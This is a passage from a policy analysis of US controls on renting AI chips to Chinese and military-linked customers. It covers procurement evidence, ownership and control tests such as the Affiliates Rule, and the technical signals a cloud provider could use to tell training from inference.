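A second Reuters investigation found a much closer military connection. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The article focuses mainly on Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put the university on the Entity List in 2001. Its management school bought two H200 chips in October for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000, from a little-known Chinese company.

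The university's rentals are more relevant to cloud policy, and the headline does not mention them. It signed five contracts in 2026 for computing capacity from Chinese suppliers:

- Its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts in January, each for access to servers with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error.
- Further contracts covered servers with eight A100s and eight A800s, both older Nvidia chips.
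- One of its institutes bought access in April to at least 24 A100s, for simulations of structures and fluid flow.

Fluid simulation is basic to designing missiles, but also cars and wind turbines, and the records do not show which use the institute intended. The H200 contracts cost about 441,000 yuan each. That works out to roughly $1.50 per chip-hour if each contract covered a single server, which suggests that each did. On that assumption, the five contracts cover 56 chips with the combined computing power of about 29 H100s, less than 4% of the remote access rule's threshold.

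The rule would therefore do little about the best-documented rentals by a military-linked institution. Baptista found little information about where the chips came from or where the servers were. If the servers are in China, the breach of American controls happened earlier, when someone smuggled the chips in or when a licensed buyer of H200s broke its promise not to rent them to anyone on the Entity List. If the servers are abroad, the university's use falls far below the threshold. The rule could then apply only to the supplier, if a Chinese reseller had rented a large block abroad and sublet one server from it to the university.

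The records are also weaker evidence of delivery than of intent. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the notice of the two H200s doesn't confirm that they arrived or where they came from. Still, a notice naming a winning bidder is stronger evidence than a call for bids, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the winner.

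Other universities in the Reuters records bought chips. Shenzhen University, which had rented through AWS two years earlier, bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan. It is unknown why the university switched to buying, but its purchase shows that a customer who loses access to a foreign cloud may be able to get a few chips in China.

Some of the evidence people cite in this debate is about buying chips rather than renting them through the cloud. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found a winning-bid notice from June for a state computing center on the Entity List. The order was for "one batch" of two Nvidia products, a graphics card called the RTX 5090 and a desktop AI computer called the DGX Spark, at 148,500 yuan, about $22,000. That price buys office workstations. Nvidia sells the desktop computer openly in China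 and makes a special version of the card for the Chinese market, which may be what the center ordered. The sale could still break the rules, because the Entity List restricts sales to this center. The notice is evidence that a listed buyer could find a domestic seller, but it doesn't show whether listed institutions rent chips abroad.

All these records come from institutions that publish their purchases. A PLA unit with a classified budget would not appear in them, so the small quantities may reflect what the military discloses more than what it uses.

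### Civilian models in military use

The PLA needs far less computing power to adopt a model that a civilian company has already trained on rented chips than to train its own. DeepSeek V3's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes in 8-bit form, and a server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. One server of the kind that Northwestern Polytechnical rented can therefore run DeepSeek V3, which took nearly three million chip-hours to train.

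American officials have made the strongest accusations against DeepSeek. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official also said that DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, and that the company was trying to get remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Reuters could not verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

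The 150 mentions are good evidence that the PLA is interested in the model, but weak evidence that the company helped, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and a contractor can install them on an army server without telling DeepSeek. The official said the company's help went beyond releasing the weights, but published nothing to support this.

Alibaba faces a similar accusation. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 on a White House memo that accused the company of helping the Chinese military in operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the memo's claims, and Alibaba rejected them. The claims concerned customer data and technical services, which Alibaba could provide from its own data centers in China without renting chips abroad.

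Published research by Chinese military institutions is more reliable evidence, because the researchers describe what they built. In a June 2024 paper, researchers including members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and intelligence work. They had adapted it from an early version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for download. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the researchers ignored them. They fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, so the paper describes an experiment rather than a working system.

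ChatBIT also complicates the case for restricting rental. It was built on Llama, which Meta trained, and no limit on Chinese cloud customers would have kept Llama from the PLA. Restricting rental can weaken the military's supply of models only to the extent that the military wants Chinese models whose developers need rented chips to make them.

The PLA now seems to prefer Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. It also described a study in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. This is the researchers' own claim about a simulation, and speed alone does not show that the assessments were good.

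DeepSeek, however, did not need a foreign cloud to make V3, the model that first drew this attention. It used H800 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. The official's claim that DeepSeek was seeking access to Southeast Asian data centers, if correct, concerns its later models.

Alibaba fits the argument better, since losing its Southeast Asian clusters would probably delay or weaken the next Qwen. But there is much less public evidence that the PLA uses Qwen than that it uses DeepSeek, and the one tender in the Reuters review does not show whether Alibaba trained the requested model on rented chips.

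## Establishing who owns and controls a customer

Northwestern Polytechnical University signed its computing contracts with Chinese suppliers in its own name. If the servers were abroad, the provider that ran them may have seen only a supplier's name. A rule to restrict or supervise rentals by Chinese or military customers works only if providers can tell who those customers are.

### What a provider sees at sign-up

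A customer who rents one server by the minute may give the provider only a name, an email address and a payment card. Before signing a large lease, a provider can ask for much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which is mainly for chip sellers, suggests asking for the customer's address, website, line of business and business licence, and where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If someone else will use the chips, it suggests asking for that user's name, address and headquarters too. It also suggests checking when the customer was formed, because a company formed after October 2022, when the chip controls began, may exist to get around them.

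The provider has to work out the rest from other records, all of which have gaps:

| Fact | Where a provider can look | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Registered name | Business licence or certificate of incorporation | Who runs the company |
| Directors | Company register | Who chose them |
| Shareholders | Company register, or the customer's own statement | Whether they hold the shares for someone else |
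| Ultimate parent | The shareholders' own shareholders, often in several countries | Any layer in a country with a closed register |
| Source of payment | Name and country on the bank account | Who lent or gave the customer the money |
| Final user | A reseller's records, if it shares them | Users further down the chain |

A Chinese business licence names the company's legal representative but not its shareholders. Tan adds that anonymous shell companies can hide the real owner, and that private networks can disguise where a user is connecting from.

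Resellers are the hardest case because the provider has no contract with the final user. BIS treats it as a red flag if a cloud company cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. It recommends getting a signed statement that they are not, and requiring customers to pass the same export rules on to their own customers. A signed statement makes it easier to punish a reseller who lied, but the provider still does not learn who the users are.

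### Four ways to test a customer

The simplest test is to compare the customer's name with a list. In November 2026 Malaysia advised its data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on American blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Operators can check those names quickly, but the check will not identify a customer that one of the seven companies owns under a different name.

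A headquarters test, like the one in the remote access rule, does not need a list, so it covers companies that no official has investigated. Morrison Foerster point out that China includes Hong Kong under American export controls. But the test might clear Megaspeed, whose head office is in Singapore. A provider also has to look beyond the certificate of incorporation. Tencent's parent company, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its head office in Shenzhen. And companies can move their head offices. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved from China to Singapore in 2025.

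An ownership test treats a company as restricted, wherever it operates, if restricted parties hold a set proportion of its shares, usually half. The result is only as accurate as the records of who holds those shares.

A control test identifies who can direct the company. An investor with a small stake may have control because it can choose the directors, has lent the company money it depends on, or supplies its senior staff. Such arrangements are not always meant to hide anything. China limits foreign ownership of internet companies, so Alibaba and others raised money abroad through holding companies that control some of their Chinese businesses by contract, while Chinese citizens hold the shares in those businesses. A provider that counted only shares would conclude that part of Alibaba belonged to someone else. The drawback is that the test depends on private agreements, which providers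 rarely see and two honest reviewers might interpret differently.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, BIS applied the Entity List only to the organisations named on it. The restrictions covered a listed company's branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS also listed them. According to the rule that changed this (Federal Register, 2025), listed organisations could set up new companies to receive goods, and BIS then had to list each of those too.

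The new rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50% or more, directly or through other companies. Listed parties are those on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain Treasury sanctions lists. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company they own. The Treasury has long used the same threshold for its sanctions, and BIS adopted it so that exporters could reuse their existing checks.

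The rule is based on ownership rather than control. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, points out that it also extends restrictions from a listed company only to the companies it owns, not to its unlisted parent. If a listed PLA supplier belongs to a large unlisted group, an exporter can still sell to the group's other subsidiaries.

BIS also treats it as a red flag when a listed party holds a significant minority stake in a company or shares board members with it, and the exporter must look into the connection. Red Flag 29 applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a company but cannot find out how much. The exporter must then determine the size of the stake, get a licence or find an exemption before shipping.

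Exporters are strictly liable, so BIS can penalise them for an honest mistake about ownership. The remote access rule is more lenient, since it applies only to a supplier with "knowledge" of the customer.

BIS expected the Affiliates Rule, which covers thousands of companies, to produce only about 205 extra licence applications a year. Either BIS thought few of these companies buy controlled goods, or it expected exporters to turn them away without applying.

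The rule was in force for only six weeks. China responded by limiting rare earth exports, and the two governments then agreed a truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. Days before the year ended, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. The rule could therefore return within weeks, or the two governments could negotiate another suspension.

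In the meantime, the name-by-name standard applies. An exporter can deal with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, but probably breaks the law if the subsidiary acts as a front for its parent.

Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would not clearly stop a provider from renting chips to these subsidiaries, because the Entity List itself does not clearly cover rental. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reads the rule more broadly and includes cloud services among the contracts that require ownership tracing. That reading is prudent for a provider that also sends its customers software, but it goes further than BIS's opinions on cloud computing. The ownership test could matter much more if Congress passes RASA. Tan presumes that cloud controls would then automatically cover listed Chinese companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries.

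### Anthropic's test for its own customers

Companies can also set their own ownership tests. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models over the internet, already barred customers in China. But companies from China and other excluded regions were still getting access, including through subsidiaries abroad, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation controlled from an excluded region through ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

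Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the block as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's terms already excluded China itself, so the change mainly affected Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

Anthropic's test is broader than the Affiliates Rule in that it counts any Chinese company as a restricted owner, listed or not. Its ownership threshold is slightly higher, at more than half rather than BIS's half or more, but the test also covers control, so Anthropic can refuse a customer below the threshold. A private company can use a test this vague because it can turn customers away on suspicion. BIS needs a firmer test because exporters face penalties for getting it wrong. BIS also lets companies covered by the Affiliates Rule apply for an exemption.

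A cloud provider could put Anthropic's clause in its own contracts, but few providers that depend on Chinese tenants would want to. The Japanese provider that serves Tencent, for example, would lose a $1.2 billion contract.

### Three companies in Singapore

Suppose three companies headquartered in Singapore each ask a Japanese provider for 1,000 B200s, three times the remote access rule's limit. None is on a list, and their other shareholders are Singaporeans with no ties to China.

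- **Harbour** has two Chinese shareholders on the Entity List, one with 30% and the other with 25%.
- **Causeway** belongs half to a Singapore holding company, and a listed Chinese company owns half of that holding company.
- **Lantern** has one listed Chinese shareholder, with 20%. A private agreement lets this investor choose most of the directors, and it has also lent Lantern the money for the lease.

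Harbour's two listed shareholders hold 30% and 25%, for a total of 55%, so the Affiliates Rule would cover Harbour even though neither has a majority. The headquarters test is less certain to cover it, because neither shareholder is clearly its parent.

Causeway is more complicated. Multiplying the two stakes gives the listed company's economic interest:

0.50 × 0.50 = 25%

The Affiliates Rule tests ownership one level at a time instead of multiplying stakes along the chain. Kharon describes the calculation as resetting at each level. The holding company counts as restricted because a listed company owns half of it, and Causeway then counts as restricted because the holding company owns half of it. One odd result is that the rule would not apply if the listed company held 49% of the holding company and the holding company held all of Causeway, even though the listed company's interest in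 Causeway would rise from 25% to 49%.

| Test | Harbour | Causeway | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on a list | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Headquarters | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Affiliates Rule, if in force | Fails, at 55% | Fails, at half of each level | Passes, with red flags |
| Anthropic's majority line | Fails, at 55% | Passes, since half is not more than half | Passes, at 20% |
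| Control | Depends on whether the two shareholders act together | Depends on who runs the holding company | Fails |

The table assumes that Anthropic adds separate Chinese holdings together, as its wording suggests.

Lantern is the company most clearly under Chinese direction, but it passes every test based on names, addresses and shares. The provider would learn who directs it only by reading the shareholders' agreement and the loan contract. Anthropic's wording on control could cover Lantern if Anthropic learned of the arrangement. If BIS had specific evidence of a risk, it could also put Lantern on the Entity List by name, whatever the size of the stake.

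The remote access rule could also apply if Lantern was training models on its investor's behalf, because it covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company headquartered in China. The provider's chips would then need a licence. But the provider would have to know whom the work was for, and it could not learn that from Lantern's share register.

### How many companies the lists leave out

The data company WireScreen (2025) identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the Affiliates Rule would restrict because of their listed owners, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. On those figures, a provider that only matched names against the list would recognise about 6% of the restricted companies. Kharon, another data company, found that almost none of the affiliates it counted had ever appeared on a government list. Hundreds were in trade and finance hubs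 outside Russia and China, so a check limited to customers with Chinese addresses would miss them.

Older counts are much lower. Sayari, another data company, started with 83 companies on American lists of Chinese military companies and found 512 subsidiaries in which those companies owned at least half, or about six each. When it started with the 58 Chinese organisations that BIS had named as military end users, it found only 86 subsidiaries. These counts may be lower partly because both searches stopped after three layers of ownership. They also depend on which companies are on the starting list.

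All three companies sell ownership tracing, so they have a commercial interest in figures that make it look necessary. The figures also do not measure how many restricted cloud customers a provider would miss, because most of WireScreen's 20,000 entities will never rent an AI chip. They do show that patient researchers can trace a good deal of Chinese ownership from outside, since Sayari worked from Chinese public records.

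A subsidiary's name often does not reveal its military ties. Sayari found that the names and stated business of the military end users' subsidiaries did not refer directly to the armed forces. But the subsidiary may be the part of the group that works with them. In September 2025 BIS listed Shanghai Suochen, which makes engineering software, for its work for military industry. Kharon then identified several unlisted companies two levels below it that had dealt with the PLA and other military customers for years.

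Ownership can also change faster than the lists. Kharon uses Shanghai Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, as a case study of listed companies that quickly launch new subsidiaries. Kharon also describes the British owner of PremiAir, an aviation company that BIS listed over helicopters for an Iranian military customer. He transferred several of his other companies to associates and relatives, both before and after the listing. An ownership test would clear those companies if their new owners were not listed, even if the old owner still had influence over the companies.

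### Access to ownership records

China's company register publishes the names of registered shareholders, but in 2023 some Chinese services that resell this data reduced what foreign users could see. Since November 2024, China has also required companies to report their beneficial owners, but that register is for Chinese authorities and financial institutions, not the public.

Singapore has a similar gap. Anyone can buy a record of a company's shareholders there, so a provider could find out that the listed investor owns 20% of Lantern. A separate register would list the investor as a controller because it has the right to choose most of the directors, but only officials can consult that register.

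Parker Poe warns that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit exporters from obtaining some of the ownership data they need, and says that no commercial screening tool adds up holdings by owners on different lists. BIS was more optimistic in the Affiliates Rule, noting that vendors already carry out 50% checks for Treasury sanctions. The lack of automatic totals should not matter much for a large lease, because a compliance officer who knows that two listed companies hold 30% and 25% of a customer can add the figures manually, though finding both shareholders is harder.

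American banks have more experience with these questions. They must generally ask a business customer which individuals own 25% or more of it and who runs it, and they may rely on the answers unless they have reason to doubt them. The Treasury's financial crime bureau is proposing to change how often banks collect this information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The same questions would not be enough for cloud providers. If Harbour's two listed shareholders were large companies with thousands of small investors, no individual would own 25% of Harbour, and it could truthfully leave the ownership section of the form blank.

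### Chinese names in Latin letters

Pinyin, the standard way to write Chinese in Latin letters, usually appears without its tone marks, so different names can look the same. The telecoms company 华为 and an unrelated business, 华威, would both appear as "Huawei". The same surname can also be spelled differently from place to place. A director with the surname 郑 may be Zheng in Beijing, Cheng in Hong Kong and Tay in Singapore. Companies also choose their own English names, which may not be translations of their Chinese ones.

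Screening software copes by accepting near matches, which produces more false alarms. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 business customers, of whom ten are restricted. Its software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

9 + (0.02 × 9,990) ≈ 209 alerts

Only nine of the 209 alerts, about 4%, are real matches. These error rates are invented, but false alarms will usually outnumber real matches when restricted customers are this rare. Staff who dismiss 200 false alarms for every nine real matches may start to dismiss the real matches too.

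A provider can avoid much of this by asking for a Chinese company's 18-character registration code, which is the same however anyone spells the name. It can then use the code to look up the company's Chinese name and registered shareholders. But Entity List entries consist mainly of names, aliases and addresses, so someone still has to match each entry to a code.

These problems are much easier to manage for the large leases that the remote access rule targets. Few customers want more than 333 B200s, so a provider can afford to have a Chinese-speaking investigator examine each one of these customers. A university renting one server through a reseller is much more likely to escape notice.

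### What the remote access rule requires

Under the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence", which includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer by persons in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

That inquiry is wider than the headquarters test, which decides whether the chips need a licence. The inquiry covers control as well as ownership, and the word "any" suggests that no stake is too small to matter. A Japanese provider that examined Lantern properly would therefore have to consider the 20% shareholder. Finding this shareholder would not mean that the chips needed a licence, but it would give the provider good reason to ask for the shareholders' agreement and to find out whom the computing was for.

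BIS's 2025 guidance lists a customer's refusal to disclose where its parent company is headquartered as a red flag, so the provider cannot take a missing answer as reassurance.

Providers also need ownership information to apply the rule's threshold. Five Singapore companies that each rent 100 B200s are each well below the limit of 333, but if all five have the same Chinese parent, that parent has access to 500 chips in one data center. A provider therefore has to trace its smaller customers' owners too, at least far enough to see which customers belong to the same group.

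## Establishing what a customer uses the computing power for

A provider can identify every shareholder of a customer without knowing what the customer uses the computing power for. For most purposes the remote access rule does not require the provider to know, because BIS based the limit on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power is involved. Johnson quotes BIS as aiming to hinder the restricted companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models", but the limit also covers running models. Use does matter for the rule's exemption for recommender systems, and it would matter much more under a ban confined to military work or under supervised rental, which depends on someone noticing misuse.

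### What a provider can see from outside

To bill a customer, a provider must know how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. The provider's equipment also produces other readings. AI chips seldom serve two customers at once, as Heim and Egan point out, so the readings from a given chip usually describe one customer's work.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
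| Chips reserved, and how they are connected | Whether the customer could train a large model | Whether it does |
| Chip-hours billed | The most computation the customer can have done | Whether that was one job or a hundred |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on the same job | The subject of the job |
| Traffic leaving the cluster | Whether the cluster is answering users | Who the users are, if answers pass through the customer's own servers |
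| Power draw | How busy the chips are, and whether they speed up and slow down together | Which model they are working on |
| Storage used | The rough size of the training data and of the finished model | What the data contain |
| Diagnostic readings from each chip | The type of arithmetic, and sometimes the kind of model | What the model is for |
| Code, data and weights | Nearly everything about the job itself | What the customer will do with the model later |

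The first six signals require no access to the customer's files. Diagnostic readings show which small programs a chip is running and how it uses its memory, but a customer that rents whole machines may install its own operating system and block the provider's diagnostic tools. Examining code, data or weights requires opening the customer's files.

The amount of data a customer stores is weak evidence of what the customer is working on. Tens of terabytes of text are enough to train a large language model, while a big collection of video or satellite images can take up thousands. A provider could therefore suspect that a customer is working with images, but could not tell from the amount alone whether they show crops or warships.

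When several companies share a data center, these signals are also split among them. The owner of the building can measure electricity use, the owner of the servers can measure network traffic, and only a reseller may know whose account a job belongs to. Anyone who wanted all of the signals would have to combine the companies' records.

The amount of computation has an advantage over the other signals as a legal trigger because it is a single number that a provider can work out from a bill. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a worldwide mechanism to pause the training of very powerful models. They consider memory speed and the speed of links between chips too complicated and variable for a trigger, though useful in follow-up checks.

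### Telling training from everyday use

The clearest technical difference between training a model and running it is how much the chips have to communicate. In a common method of training, several copies of the model work on different batches of data. After each batch they pool their corrections to the weights, so that all the copies stay the same. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, each copy has to send about 140 gigabytes:

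70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

A 500-word chatbot answer is about 3 kilobytes. One exchange of corrections between copies of a model in training therefore moves as much data as about 47 million answers, and a training run may make hundreds of thousands of exchanges. Newer training methods exchange corrections less often, which reduces this difference.

Heim and Egan add several other differences. Chips in a training cluster tend to do the same operation at the same time, so their power draw and traffic rise and fall together, and little data leaves the cluster. A cluster that serves the public sends a steady stream of short messages to many internet addresses, and its activity drops at night. It also needs fast links only within small groups of chips, so the customer's order may already suggest which kind of work it plans to do.

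*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to determine how much computation a job used and whether it was training or inference. The paper does not propose using this information to infer a customer's intentions.

It is less clear how accurately a provider could do this. Heim and Egan write that a good indicator should be sensitive (it catches the large training runs) and specific (it ignores everything else). They expect providers to achieve high accuracy on both counts, but they call their list of indicators early research and report no tests of it.

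Their confidence also depended heavily on scale, since a provider would hardly need network analysis to notice a run of 10²⁶ operations. At the remote access rule's limit of 757 H100s, there are many more possible customers and innocent explanations, so providers would have to rely more on the technical signals.

Experiments on scientific computers give some support to the idea that electricity use can reveal which programs a machine is running. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert measured the electricity used by a rack of machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to identify the programs running on them. Their method recognised particular programs in 95% of the cases where they were present, even with other activity in the background. But the researchers chose the programs from a set of standard scientific tests, and nobody was trying to hide anything.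 Such a method may do much worse with a new program, or with a customer who has a reason to disguise what they are running.

Cryptocurrency mining is a better guide to how detection works when customers don't cooperate. Amazon restricts mining on its cloud and detects it through the software that divides physical machines among users. Heim and Egan cite this as proof that providers can recognise a forbidden kind of work without reading customers' files. The example supports that claim, but AI development may be harder to recognise because its methods change every few months, whereas mining repeats one well-known calculation.

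The distinction between training and inference has become less clear. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier, a model generates large numbers of answers, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating the answers is inference, even though it is part of training. A company may also run a finished model over millions of stored documents. This is inference too, but no users are waiting and usage doesn't drop at night, so from outside it looks partly like training. Anyone writing a rule that allowed inference and restricted training would need to decide how to treat both cases.

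### Asking the customer to prove it

A customer who wants to show what it did could provide evidence of its own. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed one way in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which they designed mainly to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves. It works in four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals.
2. It also records which data it used between one copy and the next, in what order and with what settings.
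3. A checker picks some of these intervals and repeats the training for them.
4. The checker compares its weights with the developer's, allowing for small differences between machines.

Checking a training run by repeating a small part of it costs far less than the run itself. Repeating 1% of the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used for V3 would take 28,000 chip-hours, or $140,000 at the $5 an hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023.

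The method has two weaknesses as a tool for supervising customers. The checker needs the training data and the weights, which are what the customer most wants to keep private. A dishonest customer could also, in principle, hand over the record of a harmless run that never happened. Several of the method's inventors later co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), which described ways to forge a convincing record with much less computation than real training.

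Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a partial solution in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights it is holding. An inspector would later compare these fingerprints with the customer's account of the training run, making it harder for the customer to invent a run after the fact. The inspector would still need to know about every chip the customer used, including chips at other providers.

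Heim and Egan mention both proposals as possible ways for customers to confirm how they used their computing power without telling the provider more than the total amount. They say a matching "proof of inference" has yet to be explored. Even a perfect proof of how someone made a model would not establish who was going to use it.

### Machines the operator cannot look into

Some providers sell confidential computing, a service that makes inspection technically impossible. A protected area of the processor holds the keys to the customer's data. The data stay encrypted on the way to the chip, and the provider's staff and software cannot read them during processing. Before sending anything, the customer obtains from the hardware an attestation, a signed statement that the hardware is genuine and has loaded the expected software. Banks and hospitals want this service for ordinary confidentiality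 reasons.

Since the H100, Nvidia has offered confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the cloud provider. In this mode, Nvidia also switches off the chip's performance counters, because an outsider might use the readings to work out what the chip is doing. The provider therefore loses those diagnostic signals too. It can still count chip-hours, measure electricity use and see how much traffic passes through its network, so it can still apply a limit based on the size of a workload.

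If attestation can show a customer that the provider has not tampered with the software, it could also show a provider or regulator that the customer is running a particular approved program, without revealing the customer's data. This would suit a company that runs the same program for months, but it would be awkward for developers, who rewrite their code daily and would need approval for each new version.

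Another approach is to build limits into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues list several proposals, including a cap on the total operations a chip may perform, licences that must be renewed for the chip to keep working, and restrictions on the size of the cluster it can join. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready to use. Such limits would also control the amount of computing without revealing its purpose.

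### Why military purpose is harder to see than job type

Training a language model to translate tourist brochures involves the same operations as training one to translate intercepted messages. The training text may also be identical, since both models need broad knowledge of the two languages. A provider that monitored every signal in the table and read the training data could therefore identify a translation model but might still not know what it would be used to translate.

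The customer may not have decided on a military use at that point. Developers usually train a general model first and adapt it to particular tasks afterwards, and the second step is very cheap. ChatBIT, the military chatbot that PLA researchers adapted from one of Meta's models, gives an idea of how cheap. The original model had 13 billion weights, and the researchers adapted it with about 100,000 records. Suppose each record was 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which makes 50 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so one pass through the records would take:

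6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

One H100 working at 40% of its top speed can do that much computation in less than three hours. Training DeepSeek V3 took about a million times as much chip time. Monitoring for large jobs would therefore not detect the step that turned a civilian model into a military one, and the PLA could do that step on a machine of its own.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 had a similar problem. It added a new entry to BIS's list of warning signs, which applied when a provider rented out computing power to help train a model whose weights the rule controlled for a company headquartered in particular countries. The rule broadly controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A provider could probably have recognised a training run and calculated its size, but the developer might decide whether to publish the weights,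 and so whether the model was open or closed, only after the run was over. The warning sign was removed when BIS rescinded the rule, but any test that depends on what happens to a finished model has the same problem.

Reading a customer's data would sometimes show whether the work is military. Sonar recordings labelled by class of submarine, for example, have few civilian uses. But many cases would remain doubtful, as with Northwestern Polytechnical's fluid simulations. A model that finds vehicles in satellite images could likewise serve an insurer or an artillery unit.

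Heim and Egan acknowledge that a provider can ask customers to state their purpose but will struggle to verify the answer. The answer still has some value, because a customer who then trains something quite different has lied in writing. For evidence of military purpose, a provider has to look mainly at who the customer is, including its contracts, research partners, staff and past work.

### The exemption for recommender systems

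The remote access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so whether a provider needs a licence can depend on what its customer uses the chips for. A provider that rents thousands of chips in Malaysia to ByteDance may not need a licence if ByteDance uses them to choose videos for TikTok users, but it does need one if ByteDance uses them for a chatbot.

To rely on the exemption with confidence, a provider would want to establish four facts:

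- **The customer has a use for a recommender.** This is easy for a large online shop or video service, whose business is public.
- **The cluster is running one.** The technical signals can help with this.
- **It is not running much else.** This is much harder, because the same customers also develop language models.
- **The use has not changed since the last check.** The rule covers later changes of use, as Morrison Foerster explain, so a cluster that moves from ranking videos to training a chatbot can come under the licence requirement.

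A provider would have a reasonable chance with the second if the recommender has a traditional design. Such a system keeps very large tables with a row of numbers for each user and each product. To predict whether someone will watch a video, it looks up a few rows and does a fairly small calculation, so it spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. A language model does far more arithmetic for each number it fetches, a ratio engineers call arithmetic intensity. Diagnostic readings from the chips would show the difference.

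Recommendation systems are becoming more like language models. Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have both published recommenders based on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. These systems treat a person's viewing history somewhat like a sentence and predict what comes next. They do the same kind of arithmetic as a language model, and training them produces similar traffic between chips. A cloud provider that relied on technical signals could mistake one for the other.

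The size of the largest deals makes the third fact harder to establish. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have about 36,000 B200s. Suppose that BIS ignores the chips used for recommendation and counts all the others towards the limit. Only 333 could then do other work without a licence:

333 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 0.9%

The provider would have to be sure that more than 99% of the cluster was ranking videos. If a monitoring system misjudged 1% of the chips, that would be 360 chips, which is more than the allowance. ByteDance reportedly also wants the cluster for research and development, so it would most likely use it for both.

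Separating the work physically would help. The provider could run the recommender on separate machines, with no fast link to the others, and compare the activity there with the customer's public traffic. It could go further and run the software itself as a managed service, with the customer supplying only data and instructions. The provider would then know what the chips were doing because it had installed the program.

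Large internet companies would probably resist the second arrangement. ByteDance's recommendation algorithm is among its most valuable secrets, and since 2020 the Chinese government has restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations. ByteDance might need Beijing's permission to show the code to a provider in Malaysia.

BIS has given providers more explicit instructions about checking who a customer is than about checking what it uses the computing power for. A careful provider could confirm that a customer runs a video service and that its cluster behaves broadly like a recommender system, but it would have to accept the customer's word for much of the rest. Establishing use is urgent for operators with existing Chinese tenants, because they must decide before 17 February 2027 whether the exemption covers them or they need a licence.

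### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies that rent computing power entrust the provider with their most valuable property. A developer's code and model weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and its data may include other people's medical or financial records. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own AI models, so a customer that lets its provider inspect a training run may be revealing its work to a competitor. A foreign customer also worries that American agencies could obtain whatever the provider collects.

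Heim and Egan expect that requirements with a significant effect on privacy would provoke an industry backlash and make American providers less attractive. But they argue that a threshold based on size needs only information already on the customer's bill and order. Their earlier paper argued that this approach therefore involves no trade-off with privacy.

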